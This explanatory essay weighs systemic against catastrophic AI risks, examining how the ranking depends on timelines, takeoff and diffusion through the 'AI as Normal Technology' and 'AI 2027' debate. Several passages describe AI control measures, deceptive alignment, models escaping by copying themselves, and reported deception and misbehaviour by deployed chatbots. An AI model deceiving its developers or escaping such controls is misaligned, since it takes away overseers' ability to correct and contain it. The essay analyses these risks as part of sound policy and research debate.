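# Systemic or catastrophic AI risks first: how the ranking depends on timelines and takeoff

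## What is being ranked, and what do timelines, takeoff and diffusion mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do large-scale harm in two ways. Systemic harm is social damage that no single AI system causes alone. It builds up gradually as millions of people and organisations use AI, and it includes job losses, wider surveillance, the concentration of wealth and power, and weaker democratic institutions. Catastrophic risks are possible disasters, the most extreme of which is human extinction. For example, terrorists might use AI to help build a weapon that kills on a mass scale, or people might lose control of misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

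Money, political attention and researchers' time are limited, so people who worry about AI have to decide whether systemic or catastrophic risks should come first. The best-known case for putting systemic harms first is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do it and left people in charge. The word "normal" caused some confusion, and five months later Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had not meant mundane or predictable.

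### The harms and the condition

Some of the systemic harms listed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay are economic: heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and rising inequality. Others are political: concentration of power, mass surveillance by governments, democratic backsliding and a new tool for authoritarian rulers. The rest are entrenched bias and discrimination, a loss of trust between people, unreliable public information and a weaker free press. Narayanan and Kapoor put these harms first on the condition that AI is normal technology, in which case, they write, the systemic risks "become far more important than the catastrophic ones". They reason that people and organisations pursuing their own interests cause these harms, while AI amplifies instabilities that a society already has. They cite the precedent of the Industrial Revolution, with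 its rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation.

So a technology can be normal in this sense and still do a great deal of damage. The journalist Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that railways and oil produced powerful monopolies, and that American meatpacking and coal mining went through years of dangerous chaos before regulators caught up.

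Narayanan and Kapoor compare systemic risks with accidents, arms races in which firms or countries deploy AI carelessly, misuse, and misalignment. They leave out military AI, which they think needs its own analysis, so the ranking is of little use to a defence ministry. The two groups also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor class concentrated power as a systemic risk, but they also warn that a sufficiently large company with poor safety practices might take civilisation down with it.

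The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, such as a takeover by uncontrollable AI, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller AI-driven harms build up until social structures give way. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend shifting focus roughly from decisive to accumulative risks, but they add that the harms they have in mind are unlikely to be existential. Their ranking therefore puts damage that humanity would probably survive above damage that it might not, so it cannot be based on the size of the worst case.

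### What a ranking can order

The obvious quantity to rank is expected damage, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose AI-driven inequality is certain to reduce a society's welfare by 100 units, while loss of control would reduce it by 20,000 units but has only a 1% chance of happening. The expected damage is 100 for inequality and 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 for loss of control, so loss of control ranks first. If the probability of loss of control were 0.1% instead, its expected damage would be 20 and inequality would rank first.

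The ranking depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate odds, but for AI risk there is no useful record of similar events and no precise model, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations built on such estimates. That is reasonable, but it means their own claim that systemic harms are "far more important" can hardly rest on such a calculation. They rely instead on a judgement about the kind of uncertainty involved. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help to settle it.

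A ranking can also order harms by urgency, meaning how soon the chance to act runs out. A harm due in 2045 is urgent now if the defence against it takes nineteen years to build. Action on a harm due next year may wait if a government can repair the damage afterwards, for instance by compensating workers in one shrinking occupation. Extinction allows no repair, and some systemic harms, such as the loss of a free press, may allow very little.

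Risks can also be ranked by where the next unit of money or attention does the most good. In the invented example with a 1% chance of losing control, suppose another million dollars would reduce the damage from inequality by 1%, saving 1 unit, but would reduce the chance of losing control by only a thousandth of its present value, saving 0.2 units. The million would do five times as much good against inequality, even though loss of control is the larger expected harm. Crowding can produce this result, because the first researchers in a field tend to pick the easy problems. Narayanan and Kapoor partly reason this way when they complain that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects questions such as how threat actors actually use AI. They want more money for the neglected questions and describe research funding as an area where compromise between the camps is healthy.

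A change in the expected arrival date of powerful AI can also reorder spending priorities, even if the harms stay the same size. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* separates the probability that powerful AI arrives by a given date from the good a strategy would do if that date proved right, which it calls "leverage". Forethought's companion piece, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, gives examples. Backing a candidate for a junior political office is worth more if powerful AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidate has time to rise. Detailed plans that use only existing safety techniques are worth most if powerful AI arrives soon.

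Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify which of these orders they mean. Since they reject the calculations and recommend a "shift in focus", the fairest reading is that they think systemic harms deserve more attention and resources than catastrophic risks. That ranking depends directly on urgency and the value of the next dollar, and also on a rough judgement of expected damage.

### The other camp

The most prominent opponents of the normal technology view work at or with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published the same April, describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and changes the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. The group has since updated its forecasts several times. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and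 colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Late in 2025 the two camps wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which contains definitions that both sides accept.

### Three speeds

A timeline is the time until AI reaches a stated level of ability. People who quote very different dates sometimes have different levels in mind. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters thought 95% likely by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which an AI system can pass without being able to do a physicist's job.

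The joint statement in Asterisk sets a much higher bar, strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). It defines this as AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, act on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems, which the statement calls "humans in the cloud", could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The two sides agree on this definition but differ on how strong AGI would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they doubt that a company could finish building it in a laboratory and expect it to need a long feedback loop with the real world. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

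Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The term owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, Bostrom counted a takeoff as slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a classic fast takeoff as one that yields vastly superhuman AI within months. Even in the view that Cotra labels "slow", automated science leads to an unrecognisable world in a matter of years. The ranking depends on whether institutions have time to respond, so it makes sense to call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or a few years and slow only if it lasts decades. The *AI 2027*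 scenario is fast by this standard. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe its takeoff as running from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

Recursive self-improvement could make takeoff so quick, because AI would do the research that produces better AI, which would then do that research better still. Suppose the first such system needs twelve months to build its successor, the successor needs six months to build the next one, and each generation again halves the time. The total never exceeds two years, however many generations there are. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the gains cancel out, every generation takes twelve months, and there is no explosion. The argument over takeoff is largely about which of these patterns is closer to the truth.

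The phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers a wide range of developments. In a July 2026 machine learning conference keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan pointed out that a company might claim recursive self-improvement because a model had tried many small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked. The same phrase could describe AI that replaces the creativity of the whole worldwide research community. Narayanan also argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate achievements, and that none implies another.

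Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, including the changes in habits, firms and laws that use requires. It is therefore much broader than sales or sign-ups. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In the keynote, Narayanan divided the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: better capabilities, products built on them, early adoption, and finally adaptation, when organisations restructure around the technology. Electric power shows why the last stage takes longest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

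Writers on takeoff do not always distinguish it from diffusion. In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, arguing that terms like "superintelligence" are too vague to date. That makes takeoff easier to observe, but the measurement then includes some of the outside world's delays. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its effect on some part of the world grows. Davidson guessed several years ago that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but that people would take longer, about ten years, to deploy it across nearly all economic tasks, provided that the AI was aligned.

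### Two worlds with different dates

Two imaginary worlds show that AI can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another. In the 2030 world, a company builds strong AGI in 2030, but hospitals wait for trials, courts wait for new rules and most firms reorganise slowly. AI keeps improving at a modest pace. In the 2045 world, AI improves gradually for nearly two decades and reaches strong AGI only at the start of 2045. It then takes over AI research, and within a year the leading laboratory has systems far beyond any human, while most offices still use software they bought in 2043.

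| | 2030 world | 2045 world |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI first exists | 2030 | 2045 |
| AI is far beyond human ability | 2060 | 2046 |
| AI is in full use across the economy | 2060 | 2060 |

Strong AGI arrives fifteen years earlier in the 2030 world than in the 2045 world, so the 2030 world looks more alarming on timelines alone. But takeoff lasts thirty years in the 2030 world and one year in the 2045 world, where a government that passes one major law every few years might pass none before takeoff ends. Diffusion finishes on the same date in both.

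These combinations are not equally likely. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect it to start later. Davidson thought getting from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower, which would make the 2030 world unlikely. Still, Cotra suspects that today many people who worry little about extinction expect something like it, with AGI arriving very early and AI transforming the real world very late. People who agree that AGI is five years away can therefore still disagree about how quickly superintelligence and real-world change will follow.

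The phrase "if AI is normal technology" specifies no date or rate of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor have also given different accounts of what would undermine their view. In the 2025 guide, they said the core of their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. The ranking may depend on when AI arrives, how fast it progresses afterwards or how fast people adopt it. It may instead depend on whether people can keep control of AI, however quickly it comes.

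## Which assumptions about speed does the ranking rest on?

Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview, not to defend a single proposition, so they never lay out the case for their ranking step by step. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay nevertheless contains an argument with six premises:

1. AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. This is a claim about where harm begins, but it implies that the speed of development matters little.
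2. Diffusion takes decades. This is a claim about speed.
3. Organisations trust an AI system with consequential decisions only after it has worked reliably in less important tasks. Speed comes into this one indirectly, because testing takes time.
4. People can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of preventing misalignment. This is not about speed.
5. Catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, which may turn out to be zero. This is not about speed either.
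6. Systemic harms arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests, which can happen while AI is fully under control. Again, speed does not come into it.

Five of the premises lower the priority of catastrophic risks, and only the last concerns systemic harms. Removing the premises one at a time helps show which ones the ranking depends on.

### Deployment and diffusion

If AI spread through the whole economy in five years instead of several decades, many people would lose their jobs at once, and a few companies might become dominant before competition authorities reacted. But faster adoption alone wouldn't make AI uncontrollable, so systemic harms would still come first, perhaps by a wider margin. Narayanan and Kapoor concede, however, that adoption might be so rapid that regulators could not intervene until it was too late, so they call the adoption rate a key number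 to watch.

Slow diffusion also does little to explain why mass-casualty misuse should rank low. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan debated this point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Cotra distinguished between when AI replaces the last job and when it causes the first disaster. Medicine and law may resist full automation for a very long time, but regulation and professional caution don't restrain a terrorist, who needs no one else to adopt the technology. Narayanan agreed that massive risks would come before a fully automated economy and said that the world was in a terrible position on pandemics even without AI, but he doubted that AI adds much to the danger. The essay similarly argues that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment works against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. So the low rank of misuse depends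 on how much AI helps attackers and on how good those defences are.

Even with slow diffusion, the speed of development would matter a great deal if a system could do grave damage while still inside the company that built it, for instance by copying itself onto outside computers. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this possibility. Narayanan told Cotra that everyone should assume every model is capable of escaping and copying itself, and that safety should not depend on this being difficult.

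The word "deployment" is also ambiguous, because AI companies use their own models internally. Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project raised this problem in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI, so little stops them from using a new model immediately. If this internal use counts as deployment, deployment is not always slow, and if it doesn't, harm can begin before deployment. Either way, slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from what happens inside the AI companies, where safety depends on control.

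### Reliability and control

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the reliability premise with a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of anything important.

This safeguard can fail if organisations skip the tests. Alexander and his colleagues mention Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. A system might also pass its tests but misbehave once it has more power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard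 it as an engineering problem and expect AI to get better at detecting deception as well as committing it.

Fast development threatens the reliability premise more than fast diffusion does. If a better model comes out every three months and a proper trial takes a year, a hospital must either use a model several generations old or trust one that nobody has finished testing. If most organisations choose the newer model, the premise fails, and the ranking depends on whether other controls can contain a system that should never have had so much responsibility.

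The fourth premise concerns those controls. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which more capable AI may acquire more power, and more powerful AI may escape human control. They would rather stop capable AI from becoming powerful, whereas alignment researchers try to make sure that AI would behave well even if it became very powerful. The controls they list include auditing a system before use, monitoring it while it runs, and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They also borrow from computer security the rule of "least privilege", which gives each program access only to what its job requires. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

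Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in control depends on how capable AI becomes. They expect that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and they say this would make control much more tractable. Alexander and his colleagues accept that such controls work on AI of roughly human ability and could buy valuable time, but they expect them to fail against anything much stronger. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. An organisation with an enemy like that also has to check whether its own staff are spies, which is the counterpart of alignment. The comparison assumes an adversary far more capable than the defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be one.

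In their joint statement in Asterisk, both camps agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no such system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe. But the *AI 2027* side expects every control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The ranking no longer holds if control is impossible, because uncontrolled AI powerful enough to kill billions of people would be a worse problem than inequality, however slowly the rest of the economy was changing. But control might fail gradually, through small incidents from which people could learn. Narayanan expects this and gave Cotra three reasons. He said that progress is probably continuous by default, and that researchers can help keep it continuous by measuring the right things. He added that without continuity, the case for intervention would resemble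 a demand for costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow. The third reason explains why sudden danger would be awkward for policymakers, but it isn't evidence that danger will be gradual. The speed at which control fails affects how catastrophe ranks, because a sudden failure would leave no time to correct the mistake.

### Asteroids and nuclear war

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and further observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects that nobody can know how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to settle it. They call the uncertainty about the asteroid epistemic and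 the uncertainty about nuclear war stochastic.

Catastrophic misalignment counts as speculative because the uncertainty about it is epistemic. The argument that it is a risk depends on assumptions about how future AI will behave, and research could show whether those assumptions hold.

A speculative risk need not be small. If the measurements of YR4 had gone the other way, the estimated probability of impact would have risen towards 100%. Uncertainty about a risk is a good reason to do research, but the research has to finish before the danger arrives. The astronomers had seven years. If researchers need ten years to find out whether a kind of advanced AI reliably deceives its developers, and a company builds that AI in four, the answer will come six years too late. So a premise that seems to be only about probability also depends on a long enough timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor reduce this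 weakness by recommending early warning systems and defences that would help however AI turns out.

If misalignment were more like nuclear war, with a risk definitely above zero, the ranking could still hold as long as good controls kept the risk very low. But Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to say roughly how low, and they don't trust anyone's estimates.

Alexander and his colleagues doubt that the distinction makes sense. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0% or 100%, and everyone else has to work with incomplete information. This shows that the boundary is blurred, but not that research would be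 equally helpful on both sides of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a difference in how much research would help.

In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander and his colleagues also argue that it would be dangerous to set speculative risks aside even if the category were sound. At the start of March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. People in one extrapolated its growth in Wuhan and feared a pandemic, while people in the other thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world rarely changes that fast. Those who waited for proof acted too late. A single case can't show how often such alarms are justified, and Alexander and his colleagues mention a false one, the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. They claim only that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a situation were safe.

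Their most damaging objection to the ranking, in an appendix under the heading "Random Gripes", is that many systemic harms are speculative too. Nobody has a precise model of how AI affects social trust, and AI might even improve it. The risk could therefore turn out to be zero, which makes it speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition. Heavy job losses in particular occupations are not speculative, since the essay reports that copywriters and translators have already suffered them. The definition therefore puts some systemic harms in the same category as catastrophic misalignment, and it can't justify ranking all of them higher.

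In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us" and that he had misidentified what the disagreement depends on. For example, he treats recursive self-improvement as decisive, while they think it cannot remove the limits the outside world places on AI. They offered moderated conversations instead of a point-by-point rebuttal. Their complaint about self-improvement is fair, but none of their examples is about speculative risk, so they did not answer the objection about social trust.

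### Two statements about takeoff

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to contradict themselves on the speed of progress. In the essay, they write that their argument for slow impact applies even if progress in AI methods is "arbitrarily sped up". In the debate with Cotra, published the same month, Narayanan said, "Slow takeoff is core to my thinking". These statements conflict if takeoff means growth in AI's abilities, because an argument that holds at any speed of progress doesn't depend on slow progress.

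Narayanan added that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". He seems to mean what Davidson calls impact takeoff, which concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities. On this reading, the two statements are consistent. AI methods may improve at any speed, but the world would still change slowly because diffusion takes decades.

But if slow takeoff just means slow impact, it is the conclusion of the argument about diffusion, so it can't support that argument. It also doesn't address the worry Cotra had just described, that AI companies might use AI almost exclusively for further AI research, so that its effects on everyone else would come late and suddenly. Even if ordinary firms adopt AI gradually, the transition might take only a few years, too little time for governments to respond properly.

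The claim about arbitrary speed covers only how fast AI affects the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor extend it to danger by assuming that risks arise mainly at deployment, and this assumption is weakest for AI companies using their own models.

They have given more weight to the speed of development since then. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a 2026 note about automation at Anthropic, Narayanan welcomes the fact that AI research still has to wait for people. He thinks people need not check every task, but must be involved at enough points to oversee the process as a whole. Fully automated self-improvement would remove them from that process, and Narayanan writes that this is where the balance between people and AI "can break". He therefore considers it a better target for regulation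 than the amount of computing power a company uses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit social transformation more than AI's abilities do. But they also plan to measure progress towards self-improvement to get early warning of its effects.

### A slow economy and a safe one

The 2025 guide clarifies why the speed of adoption has so little to do with where catastrophe ranks. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view's implications for the economy and for safety rest on largely different arguments. On the economy, they argue that better AI will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. On safety, they argue that people can control AI without alignment or any scientific breakthrough. They say it is coherent to accept one argument and reject the other.

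Someone might think, for example, that most offices will take thirty years to reorganise around AI, but that a company could lose control of a dangerous system in five. Another person might expect mass unemployment within five years from AI that does exactly what its owners want. Crossing the two questions gives four cases for misalignment:

| | People keep control of AI | People lose control of powerful AI |
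|---|---|---|
| AI spreads over decades | Systemic harms first | Catastrophic risks first |
| AI spreads within a few years | Systemic harms first, and more urgent | Catastrophic risks first |

The order changes between columns but not between rows. For misalignment, the ranking therefore depends on whether people can keep control, and the speed of AI progress matters mainly if it causes them to lose it. Speed could do that by outpacing tests, making the first serious failure very large, or removing people from AI research altogether.

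The two arguments are not completely independent, because both assume that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If a company built AI far more capable than people with AI assistants, both the case for slow economic change and the case for easy control would be weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this elsewhere in the guide, where they warn against mixing parts of their worldview with parts of *AI 2027* and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

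Control also depends on what people decide to do. The software engineer Steve Newman reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's view to one prediction and one choice in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a reconstruction of the essay that they checked in draft. The prediction is that there is no fast route to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people in the loop and not to skimp on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. So catastrophic risks can take second place only while people keep up the audits, monitoring and limits on AI's power that defend against catastrophe. A government that cut these defences because catastrophic risks ranked second would undermine the basis for that ranking.

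### Armies and the horizon

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because of its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, and this exclusion matters most for the reliability premise. They argue that countries have no straightforward reason to race into careless deployment, since the country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race and met a fierce backlash in many countries. But nuclear weapons did set off an arms race. Unlike a hospital director, a general who fears that the enemy will automate first has a reason to skip tests.

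In its reply, the AI Futures Project questions whether anyone can separate military AI from civilian AI. OpenAI and Google, not arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin, build America's most advanced AI, and the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that wants the best AI for its army may be reluctant to restrain the civilian companies that make it. Military competition could then weaken civilian safety rules, and an argument limited to civilian AI would leave out this cause.

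Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to look beyond what they call a horizon. They describe only a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's and people are still in charge. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Narayanan told Cotra that a world of companies run entirely by AI lies beyond the horizon. He and Kapoor don't say how far away the horizon is. Alexander and his colleagues put it at 50 to 100 years, based on the comparison with electricity, but they admit that this is a guess.

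The ranking covers only risks within the planning horizon. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can usefully plan yet for catastrophes beyond it, not that such catastrophes are improbable. Alexander and his colleagues reply that people regularly wish earlier generations had acted sooner, for instance by prescribing fewer antibiotics before bacteria became resistant. They accept that preparing for a distant danger is less valuable than preparing for a near one, but say it still has some value.

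Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly rely on slow takeoff only when they set their horizon. They write that they see no need to think further ahead because they reject fast takeoff scenarios. The horizon is a level of technology and social change rather than a date, so fast enough progress could bring it within a few years. They agree in the joint statement that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Their ranking applies only if AI is normal technology, so it would then give no guidance about which risks to put first, rather than automatically reversing.

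## Would an early arrival of strong AGI reverse the ranking?

The clearest deadline for the normal technology view is in the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025. It says that strong AGI within a decade would mean that the view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where Kapoor, the *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for short-term predictions on which the camps strongly differed and were surprised to find none.

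Both camps agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one part of a company's research, another part becomes the bottleneck, and people who lose one task to AI can probably switch to another. Strong AGI would end this pattern because, by definition, it could learn the new tasks at least as well as those people.

This condition specifies both an ability and a date, which "if AI is normal technology" does not. It was also demanding from the start. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who signed for the *AI 2027* side, all had median forecasts for strong AGI in or before 2035, so each gave the normal technology view roughly even odds or worse of holding through the decade.

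### What would count as strong AGI

The deadline is less firm than it looks, mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because a computer can simulate a chessboard perfectly. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let engineers collect better data, but this took more than two decades because the cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much valuable work to resemble driving. For example, a law firm's working knowledge is partly unwritten, and an AI system can't absorb it in a laboratory.

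If they are right, slow adoption delays strong AGI itself, because the system can't finish learning until organisations give it access. Meeting the deadline then depends on adoption as well as ability, and a very capable system could exist for years before both camps agreed that it was strong AGI. A company might also build strong AGI and keep it for internal use, which would satisfy "developed" but arguably not "deployed".

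Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that their framework might remain helpful if strong AGI develops more gradually, presumably over more than a decade, although its arrival would then fall beyond their planning horizon.

Looser definitions of AGI make its arrival date even harder to determine. One common definition is a system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects that automation makes a task cheap, so people move on to other work and the list of valuable tasks changes. The joint definition mostly avoids this problem by comparing AI with people's ability to learn, whatever the tasks are. In his July 2026 conference keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan agreed that AGI is "already here" in the sense that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving further. He still thought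 humanlike AI was a very long way off.

In a footnote to the joint statement, the *AI 2027* signatories add a different reservation, that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if there is a long gap between AI matching top humans at most jobs and matching them at nearly all. So a government that waited for strong AGI before reconsidering its priorities could be late even by the definition both sides accept.

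### How the forecasts moved

The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think its authors expected AGI in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been the single year they considered most likely for AGI, but that their median estimates were later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI would probably arrive after 2030.

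Over the following year, the group moved its forecasts earlier at some points and later at others. It also changed which milestone it emphasised, so the dates below are not all comparable.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
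| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | – |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast for an automated coder earlier because progress in coding had been faster than they expected. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project also moved its median forecasts for "top-expert-dominating AI" about a year and a half earlier. This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it is the closest of the group's milestones to strong AGI.

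The biggest change came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model.

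They responded by trying several methods. Simple extrapolations predicted that the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 estimate. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use the same recent data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also say they don't yet know why their model was wrong. A surprise that large is a good reason to expect faster progress, but also a reason to trust the model's next date less.

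In November 2025, all the signatories thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo and Lifland have since changed their forecast, and they and their co-authors now give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. For anyone at the upper end of that range, the joint prediction is now probably wrong.

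Narayanan and Kapoor have made no comparable revision. They said in the joint statement that they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan gave no sign of changing this view in his keynote, though he gave it four months before the November forecasts.

Other forecasters have moved towards earlier dates. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028 (Nextgov/FCW, *"I was seriously wrong"*, November 2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who assumed that whatever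 the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

This record makes it hard to dismiss early dates as hype. It is weaker evidence for any particular date, because a forecaster can predict the next year's models well and still be wrong about how much work remains before strong AGI.

### Time horizons and the capabilities index

For a long time, the AI Futures Project based its forecasts mainly on METR's "time horizons". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, explains that METR defines the length of each task as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. METR pays people extra for speed or success, while the models have no time limit.

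A model usually does worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance. Take a model with a horizon of 120 minutes and b = 1. It succeeds at 80% of 30-minute tasks, but only 20% of eight-hour ones. The horizon refers to how long people need for the task, so it doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours before breaking down.

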